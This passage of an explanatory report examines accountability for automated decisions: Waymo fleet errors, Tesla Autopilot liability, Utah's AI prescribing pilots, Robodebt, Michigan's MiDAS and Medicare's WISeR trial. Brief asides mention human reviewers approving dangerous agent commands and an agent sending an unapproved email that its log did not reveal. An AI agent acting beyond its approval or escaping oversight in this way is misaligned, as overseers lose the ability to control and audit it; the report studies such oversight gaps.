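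Driverless cars also make mistakes in groups, because cars in the same fleet run the same software. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly. But five Waymo cars drove into Phoenix construction zones on a single day in April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on a single day in May. A fleet with an excellent average can therefore repeat the same error in situations that its software handles badly. This also weakens the mileage calculation, which treats each mile as a separate trial.

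### Who answers for the driving?

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because the car had no driver. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must send it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice is not a fine. It is useful mainly because it gives the DMV, which controls the company's permit, a record of violations that caused no crash.

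Austin could already ticket driverless cars for passing school buses, at $300 each according to Bot Mutiny. Fines for the 24 violations the district had counted by mid-January would total $7,200, which is trivial for a company of Waymo's size. After the freeway ban, Waymo chose to stop its freeway service everywhere, and so lost it in five markets. The power to restrict a permit gives a company a much stronger reason than such fines do to make sure its corrections work.

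The UK has gone further in deciding who is responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching it. The standard is a careful and competent human driver. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must still take over when the car issues a proper request, and remains responsible for things such as insurance. If a car has no such person, a licensed operator takes on duties for the journey.

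The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, and senior managers can be personally liable. This gives companies a stronger incentive to keep honest records than a duty to keep a log does. People injured by a self-driving car can claim from its insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government aims to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

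Most cars with automated features still need an attentive driver, which makes responsibility for a crash harder to divide. The leading American verdict, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His foot was on the accelerator. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

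Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had taken his eyes off the road and was overriding the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The case was about a system that a driver has to supervise, so it doesn't determine who would pay if a Waymo with nobody at the wheel hit someone.

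Tesla had said it could not find important data from the crash. An expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes. Tesla admitted that it had handled the data badly but denied hiding it. If the expert had not recovered the data, the jury would have had to judge the car's actions without it.

Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

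## How is an AI that prescribes medicine checked?

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosing patients. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

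These scores measure a system's answers. A simulated patient doesn't use someone else's name or forget to mention a supplement, and the case ends with the diagnosis. When a system issues a prescription, someone also has to check who the patient is, whether their account is true and whether the drug will interact with others they take. Afterwards, someone has to find out whether the pharmacy received the order and how the patient did on the drug.

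Utah has let companies try AI prescribing with real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend certain state rules so that a company can test an AI product. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four medical pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, while Nolla issues new ones.

### What Doctronic checks before it renews a drug

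Doctronic's chatbot opened to Utah residents in January 2026 and charges $4 for a prescription renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The terms are in Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite its title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The attached list has about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

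The table sets the agreement's checks beside some of the things they could miss.

| What needs checking | Doctronic's check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's identity | An outside identity service, and a match with the name on the prescription label | A relative who answers the medical questions for the patient |
| The existing prescription | A photo of the label or bottle, then a search of Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records | A doctor's decision to stop the drug that never reached the pharmacy |
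| The patient's account | Questions about symptoms, side effects, new illnesses and recent tests | An illness the patient doesn't know about |
| Other drugs | A review of all current medicines and supplements | Aspirin or ibuprofen that the patient bought without a prescription and didn't mention |
| Delivery to the pharmacy | A count of orders sent successfully | A patient who never collects the drug |
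| Effects on the patient | Complaints, and any harm the company learns of | Harm that another doctor treats without telling Doctronic |

If the records conflict or the case is complicated, the AI has to pass the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to one. Doctronic has to tell pharmacists which renewals came from an AI.

A lot depends on what the patient reports. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy supplied, while a doctor's file may also show blood tests, new kidney disease or a specialist's note to stop a drug. A pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but Drug Topics (2026) notes that the chatbot can't.

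The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's file or arrange a free video appointment before renewing any prescription. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their file or take the appointment, and record their reasons if they declined. The Office argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full file matters most. But its own memo gives reason to doubt this. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and the memo mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin and lists thyroid tests among the useful contents of a file.

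### How physician review shrinks

Nolla Health's AI has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since 5 October 2026. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. In both pilots, physicians check every prescription at first and later only a sample.

| Stage of review | Nolla | Doctronic |
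|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription before it goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| A physician reviews each prescription afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physicians check a sample | Weekly | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of Doctronic's stages differ. The table follows the signed agreement, but Dinsmore and Medical Economics (2026) describe the first stage as 250 renewals in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, which might explain the differences.

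The first discrepancy matters because if 250 patients bring prescriptions for about 190 different drugs, there is little more than one patient per drug, and the AI could finish the first stage without a physician having seen it renew some of them. A requirement of 250 renewals per class would at least give blood thinners a separate record from vitamins.

Review also prevents less harm when it comes after the prescription. A physician who finds a mistake can cancel an order the patient hasn't collected, or phone the patient to tell them to stop, but can't undo doses already taken. This is a small problem for most renewals, since patients have usually taken the drug for months. But renewing a blood thinner is riskier if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription.

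### Doctronic's first results

Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic was still in the first stage seven months after the launch, and gives results for the first five months. The sample was small, but the percentages are easier to follow when applied to 1,000 requests.

Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewal in 720. A first physician would agree with about 655 of these and ask for more information in the other 65. A second physician would find renewal appropriate in about 43 of those 65, leaving about 22 that neither physician approved. The AI would pass the remaining 280 requests to a physician. Physicians would agree with that decision in 69% of cases and call it too cautious in the rest.

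Fierce Healthcare reports the combined agreement rate as 97%, but only the cases that the first physician questioned went to a second one, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. If second physicians had also reviewed some of the 655 approvals, they would probably have objected to a few. They overruled the first physician in about two-thirds of the cases they did review, so agreement with a single physician is a fairly loose standard.

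Both physicians also relied on the information the AI had collected. If a patient on a blood thinner didn't mention an ulcer, the AI and both physicians could agree on a dangerous renewal. The physicians worked for Doctronic too, although the Office has started an independent review.

Adam Oskowitz, a physician and one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might be sensible, since its physicians thought many of the referrals were unnecessary. But the results come from the system before any such change, so they can't rule out faults in a retuned version, just as miles driven on Waymo's older software can't rule out a fault in its latest.

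About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and its physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

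Before the launch, Doctronic pointed to a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's own scientists wrote the study, which tested diagnosis and treatment of new complaints rather than decisions about whether someone should stay on a drug. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the pilot began (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

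### What 100 or 500 clean cases would show

If physicians approve Nolla's first 100 prescriptions without finding an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three (a 95% confidence limit). The limit would be 0.6% after 500 cases without an error, and 0.24% after Doctronic's first 1,250.

For acne creams, 0.6% may be tolerable, because most mistakes would mean irritated skin or a few weeks of useless treatment. But some topical acne drugs, such as tazarotene, are unsafe in pregnancy, so a rare mistake could be much more serious if Nolla's list includes one of them and the patient doesn't know she is pregnant.

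Some drugs on Doctronic's list can kill. Suppose its renewals seriously harm one patient in 1,000. The chance of seeing no such harm is about 90% among 100 patients, 61% among 500 and 29% among 1,250. If the service then renewed prescriptions for 100,000 people, it would seriously harm about 100 of them. Groups of these sizes could be too small to reveal internal bleeding from a blood thinner or a bad interaction between two drugs that few people take together.

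Checking only a sample of renewals catches even fewer errors. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals in a month and gets five wrong, physicians who check a random 10% have a 59% chance of missing all five. If they check 5%, the chance is 77%. Over a year they would probably notice a problem, but no physician would have checked most of the bad renewals.

Checking every case wouldn't reveal delayed harm, because the physician signs off before the harm occurs. Chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, can lower a patient's potassium over several weeks. Prednisone can thin the bones over months, and hydroxychloroquine can damage the retina after years. All three are on Doctronic's list. The record would correctly show that a physician approved the renewal, but not whether the drug later harmed the patient.

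Someone has to examine the patient later to find this kind of harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, but a patient with internal bleeding will go to an emergency department, which may never contact Doctronic. In its May memo, the Office proposed follow-up visits, which come closer to checking the patient's actual condition. People taking chlorthalidone would see a physician at day 90 to have their blood pressure and blood salts reassessed. Those on long-term prednisone would have a visit at day 60 and then every three months, with checks that include bone density.

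### The objections and the argument from access

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They argued that every refill is a clinical decision because a patient's side effects, other drugs and correct dose can all change, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they learned of the pilot only after it had started.

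The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was checking every renewal. This is a good answer for the first stage, but the pilot is meant to show whether the AI can work without that physician.

In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) objected to the later stages. It argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI would be safe by itself, and that physicians should stay involved because they questioned some of the renewals. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence first, including on whether the AI misses significant problems. It also warned of automation bias, which could weaken the first stage too if physicians get used to clicking "approve", as the programmers in Anthropic's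 experiment did. Doctronic's physicians were evidently reading some of the recommended renewals, since they questioned 9% of them. Planting a few dangerous renewals among the real ones would show how many they miss.

The Office replies that the alternative is often worse than its critics imply. According to its memo, a doctor covering for a colleague may approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already supply up to 30 days of many drugs, and in some cases more, without the prescriber's permission. One survey found that 22.1% of Utah adults had no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone whose blood-pressure tablets run out in the meantime may go without. The Office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed.

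That estimate covers every reason for missing doses, including side effects and forgetting. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, a share in which he included unaffordable drugs. A $4 renewal could prevent only some of those deaths, and the pilot has not yet measured how many. The Office also concedes that its comparisons are incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Missing records matter most in long-term illness.

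Still, the board's letter compares the AI with a physician who reassesses each patient carefully, and many patients don't get that kind of review. A fair test would compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed their prescriptions elsewhere, and count missed doses and hospital admissions in both groups. People who choose to renew through a chatbot may be healthier or better organised than those who don't, so finding a similar group would take care.

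Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes bills to license AI medical services, told Perrone that the opposition comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. The state took some of the critics' advice. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the Office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that patients on any of three blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. Perrone reports that by July several drugs had come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

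### Who is liable for a bad prescription?

If the AI renews a blood thinner for a patient with an undiagnosed ulcer who then bleeds badly, the patient could sue Doctronic, the physician named on the prescription or the pharmacy.

In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to prove that the care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner and that this caused the injury. The state's agreement with Doctronic preserves patients' right to sue. But the Office found that the company's terms of service included a statement that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Many US courts refuse to enforce such waivers for medical care, but they can still discourage patients from suing.

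In May, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot, because it believed Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. Nolla's agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), has from the start forbidden any term that limits the company's liability for harm from the AI's outputs. It also requires Nolla to submit its terms for review before launch.

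Doctronic also has malpractice insurance, as Medical Economics reported in January. But a liability policy normally pays only what the company legally owes, so if a disclaimer defeated the patient's claim, the insurer would pay nothing.

Patients may also have trouble getting evidence. Doctronic has to log every decision point in its system, which is more than most of the agent software Dai and colleagues examined does. But the agreement exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. A patient who wanted to know what the chatbot had asked might need a lawsuit to get the log from Doctronic.

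In the first stage, a physician who approves a bad renewal probably bears much the same responsibility as for any other prescription. Later, a physician's name can appear on renewals that they never read. Utah has agreed not to take licensing action against a physician who was only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. This protects the physician's licence but doesn't prevent a lawsuit, in which the patient would point to the name on the bottle and the physician would argue that they never treated the patient.

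Pharmacies can be liable for supplying the wrong drug or ignoring an obvious danger, but US courts generally don't expect a pharmacist to second-guess a prescription that looks normal. They reason that the prescribing doctor knows the patient and has weighed the risks. This argument is much weaker when no doctor has looked at the case, so pharmacies could face more claims as physician review shrinks. The American College of Physicians wants responsibility clearly assigned before that happens.

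### Is the AI a doctor or a device?

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and both agreements leave the company to obtain any federal permission it needs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its advice and don't have to rely mainly on it. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, which would matter for an AI that judged acne from photographs.

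As long as a physician approves every renewal, Doctronic could argue that its AI only advises the physician, although the chatbot also questions patients directly. That argument fails once renewals go out without a physician's approval, so the same software might need the FDA's permission in the third stage even if it didn't in the first.

Doctronic's executives instead regard their AI as practising medicine, which the states regulate. They would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. An FDA spokesperson said in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Perrone reports that the FDA plans a hands-off approach. Federal law also restricts prescribing to licensed professionals, and it is unclear whether a state waiver satisfies this requirement.

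The lack of FDA approval leaves patients without an independent check before the product reaches them, but it may help them in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of device approval blocks many state-law claims against the manufacturer, a defence Doctronic can't use because it has no such approval.

The FDA did review an earlier medical AI, IDx-DR, and authorised it in April 2018. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 819 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it, beating targets that the researchers had agreed with the FDA in advance. Specialist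 graders had used more detailed images to establish who had the disease. The trial therefore compared the AI's results with the state of the patients' eyes, whereas Doctronic's published figures compare its AI with physicians who read the same chatbot interview.

The maker of IDx-DR also carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for wrong results when a clinic uses the system as intended. This promise is easier to make for eye screening than for prescriptions. IDx-DR examines the retina directly, and it only advises the patient to see a specialist or come back in a year, when another screening might catch a case it missed. If Doctronic made the same promise, it would have to pay for some harm that happened because patients didn't mention relevant facts.

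## What happens when a government system acts on people's cases by itself?

Someone who distrusts a benefits office can't claim from a different one, whereas a patient who distrusts Doctronic's chatbot can ask a doctor to renew the prescription. Governments can also often collect what they think a person owes without suing first, by reducing a benefit or keeping a tax refund. A mistake can therefore cost people money before anyone has looked at their case.

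Australia's Robodebt scheme worked this way from July 2015 to November 2019. It used simple automation, not modern AI, and a clerk with a calculator could have done the same sums. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) contrasts it with systems that use machine learning. The scheme's failures are unusually well documented because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses.

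### How a yearly total became a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services paid benefits that depended on what a person earned each fortnight. It had long compared the incomes people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. According to the Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted each recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to supply details.

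Robodebt's designers planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. Letters told recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit the person had received.

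Suppose someone earns A$2,600 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and spends the other half on benefits, correctly declaring no income. The tax office's total is right, and so is the division:

13 × A$2,600 = A$33,800

A$33,800 ÷ 26 = A$1,300

The system now treats the person as having earned A$1,300 in every fortnight, including the 13 without work. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and stops completely at an income of A$1,000, so the system calculates that the person was entitled to none of it and issues a demand for A$6,500. The person owes nothing, but Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, here A$650.

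The yearly total would be the same for someone who really earned A$1,300 every fortnight and hid it. Without payslips or similar evidence, no one can determine whether a person with that total owes money. Zhao's two versions of March had the same problem, because the log was identical whether or not the agent had sent an unapproved email.

It also had no lawful basis. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) declared that a debt decision was invalid if it relied only on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount. Averaging might be reasonable for someone on a steady wage, but many people on benefits don't have one. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the Commission's expert gives the example of students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

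### What Robodebt cost

According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$2,000 each. Some of these people had been overpaid, and when the department recalculated their debts from other evidence, they owed at least as much as it had collected. The original demands were still unlawful because the department had made them without first establishing the debts.

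In 2020 the government promised to refund the money and cancel the outstanding debts. A class action settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. Murphy saw little evidence at the time that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then disclosed thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants, who used them to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent.

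The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. No court tried the new allegations, although Beach considered the case stronger for the period from 2017. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

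### Why the errors continued for four years

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that legislation would be needed. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

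By January 2017, the Department of Human Services was sending 20,000 notices a week, and newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. But in April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Departmental staff had contributed much to the report, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. In the example above, A$6,500 is also "accurate" in this narrow sense, because the software applied its rules correctly to the data it had.

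People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, ruled against debts based on averaged income. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, another 114 decisions accepted averaging in the circumstances, but the Commission found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law. The department didn't appeal Carney's decisions. It recalculated the winner's debt in each case but kept averaging other recipients' income. Since the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, other recipients couldn't easily find out that the argument against averaging had worked.

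In August 2018 an outside law firm also concluded, in draft advice to Social Services, that the method was unlawful, but Social Services never had the advice finalised. When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The government changed course only after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised that September that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt.

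### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that automatically accused people of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the accusations in them were wrong. Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit that MiDAS had spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of each quarter.

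The state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the computer's conclusions before it imposed fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. But accusations that involved a person were often wrong too. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that a larger review had found errors in 85% of 40,195 fully automated accusations, and in 44% of 22,589 others in which a person had played some part. Staff still let through thousands of false accusations, though the gap between the two rates doesn't measure exactly how much they contributed, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

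Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 40,000 people were falsely accused of fraud. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt. The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later refunded money it had taken.

Compensation for the other harm took much longer. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the lawsuit could include only people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). In 2022 it held that they could seek damages for a violation of the state constitution. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), which covered only about 3,000 people.

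### What official action needs besides accuracy

Better data would have prevented many of these errors, but an official action also needs legal authority. Until 2020, Australian officials used another method, income apportionment, which the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes. They worked from people's own payslips, which are much better evidence than a yearly total, but spread the income over days outside the period the law allowed. In 2023 the ombudsman found this unlawful too. A state check that compared such a debt with the department's rules would have found no error, because the rules themselves were wrong.

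People also need reasons specific enough to dispute. Robodebt's debt notices did not explain the calculation, so the person in the example would have received only a demand for A$6,500, with nothing specific to correct. If the department had told them it assumed they earned A$1,300 in a particular fortnight, they could have replied that they had no job then.

The person has to receive notice before the action takes effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, since the person may have nothing to live on while waiting. A log showing that a letter was sent doesn't establish that anyone read it. Robodebt sent letters to addresses and online accounts that former recipients might no longer use, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment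 Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency hadn't given proper notice in 2014, so people couldn't appeal in time.

Someone in the agency must also have the power and the information to reverse the action. Robodebt's designers left the compliance team's phone number off the first letters so that people would have to respond online. Staff were told to send callers back to the website, which the staff themselves struggled to use.

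Finally, affected people must realistically be able to appeal. Robodebt's victims had a right to go to the tribunal, but they needed the confidence to do so and enough understanding of the debt to challenge it. Once a tribunal finds a rule unlawful, the agency should either appeal the decision or recheck every case in which it applied that rule, because an automated system will have made the same mistake in all of them.

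### Who has to prove the debt?

Victoria Legal Aid's legal submissions set out that, under Australian law, a benefit payment became a debt if the recipient wasn't entitled to it. The department therefore had to prove that it had overpaid the person. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof in practice, because the department treated a discrepancy found by the computer as proof of a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The Australian Academy of the Humanities argues that people's tendency to see computers as objective makes this reversal easier.

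The reversal can greatly increase the number of false debts. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Suppose the system flags 1,000 people, of whom 200 owe money, and that people who owe nothing reply at the same 40% rate. Of the 800 who owe nothing, 320 reply and, in the best case, all clear their names. The other 480 receive a debt. Even if all 200 real debtors also receive one, 480 of the 680 debts, or 71%, are false.

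If the department has to prove each debt, those 480 people owe nothing until somebody finds evidence against them. The drawback is that officers would have to contact employers and would probably miss some of the 200 real debts. The government defended Robodebt as a way to recover taxpayers' money, which is a legitimate aim. But the department had legal powers to obtain employers' records, while recipients often had no way to get them. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, but under Robodebt it asked about income from up to five years earlier. Some employers had since gone out of business.

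A computer's finding can be a good reason to ask the recipient a question. If an employer's record shows a payment for work in a fortnight when the person declared no income, it is fair to ask why. A yearly total is much weaker evidence, and a failure to reply doesn't make it stronger, since the person may have moved or not understood the letter.

### American and European rules

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety, including their access to government services. It gave agencies until April 2026 to meet minimum requirements for such systems or stop using them.

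Agencies have to test the system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it afterwards and train the people who operate it. They also have to provide human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in some circumstances. The previous memorandum, from 2024, also required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, but the 2025 list does not separately require this.

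These requirements would probably not apply to an American version of Robodebt. The memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing a yearly income by 26. The memorandum also covers only federal agencies, so it would not apply to Michigan's system, which a state agency ran. Other law, including the constitutional right to due process, would still apply in both cases.

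The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a system counts as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A government can make such decisions if a law authorises them and protects the person's rights and interests. A scheme like Robodebt in the EU would therefore have needed a law that permitted automated debt decisions and included safeguards, which is roughly what Australian officials said in 2015 was necessary.

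Rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions could leave a large gap, because an agency might have an official click "approve" on every debt. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The AI Act's separate logging requirements help investigators but don't give the affected person reasons.

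### Medicare's WISeR trial

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a trial of AI in coverage decisions on 1 January 2026. Under the trial, called WISeR, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington can request advance approval of Medicare payment for more than a dozen procedures, including some spinal injections. Private companies review the requests. If a doctor doesn't request approval, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

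Software can approve a request without a person, but the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every denial. CMS also audits the companies' decisions. If a doctor provides the treatment after a denial, the regional contractor that pays Medicare's bills will refuse the claim, according to text from the Congressional Record on Congress.wiki (2026). In May, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the arrangement in effect transfers authority over these claims to the companies.

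The companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that their pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim, which gives them a reason to deny. CMS tries to counter this by paying less to companies that make inaccurate decisions and withholding payment when a patient wins an appeal. Doctors can resubmit a denied request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

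The appeal is of limited use because it applies only to a denied claim, and there is no claim until the patient has had the procedure. Before then, the doctor has to warn the patient that Medicare may not cover it. A patient who can't risk the bill may decide against the procedure, leaving nothing to appeal, and the company can still be paid. CMS's audits are the main protection for these patients, so it is important that CMS publishes the results.

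Early figures from Texas suggest that the clinicians do more than confirm the first result. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a *Washington Post* report that about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician reviewed the ones that had failed. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had failed the first stage. This is much more reassuring than the result with Anthropic's testers, who approved most dangerous commands, but the first stage still held up many requests that the physicians thought Medicare should cover. Some may have failed at first only because documents were missing.

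CMS found problems within weeks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for records about the trial. Hanson describes letters from early 2026 in which CMS confronted four of the six companies.

| Company | State | Problem raised by CMS | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The limit was three days. | Took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
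| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems that it said did not affect clinical reviews |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the released records |

A doctor who receives a decision letter with no reasons has the same problem as someone who received a Robodebt notice, because neither has a stated reason to dispute. A clinician's review doesn't fix this, because even if the clinician's decision is sound, the letter still doesn't tell the doctor why it was made.

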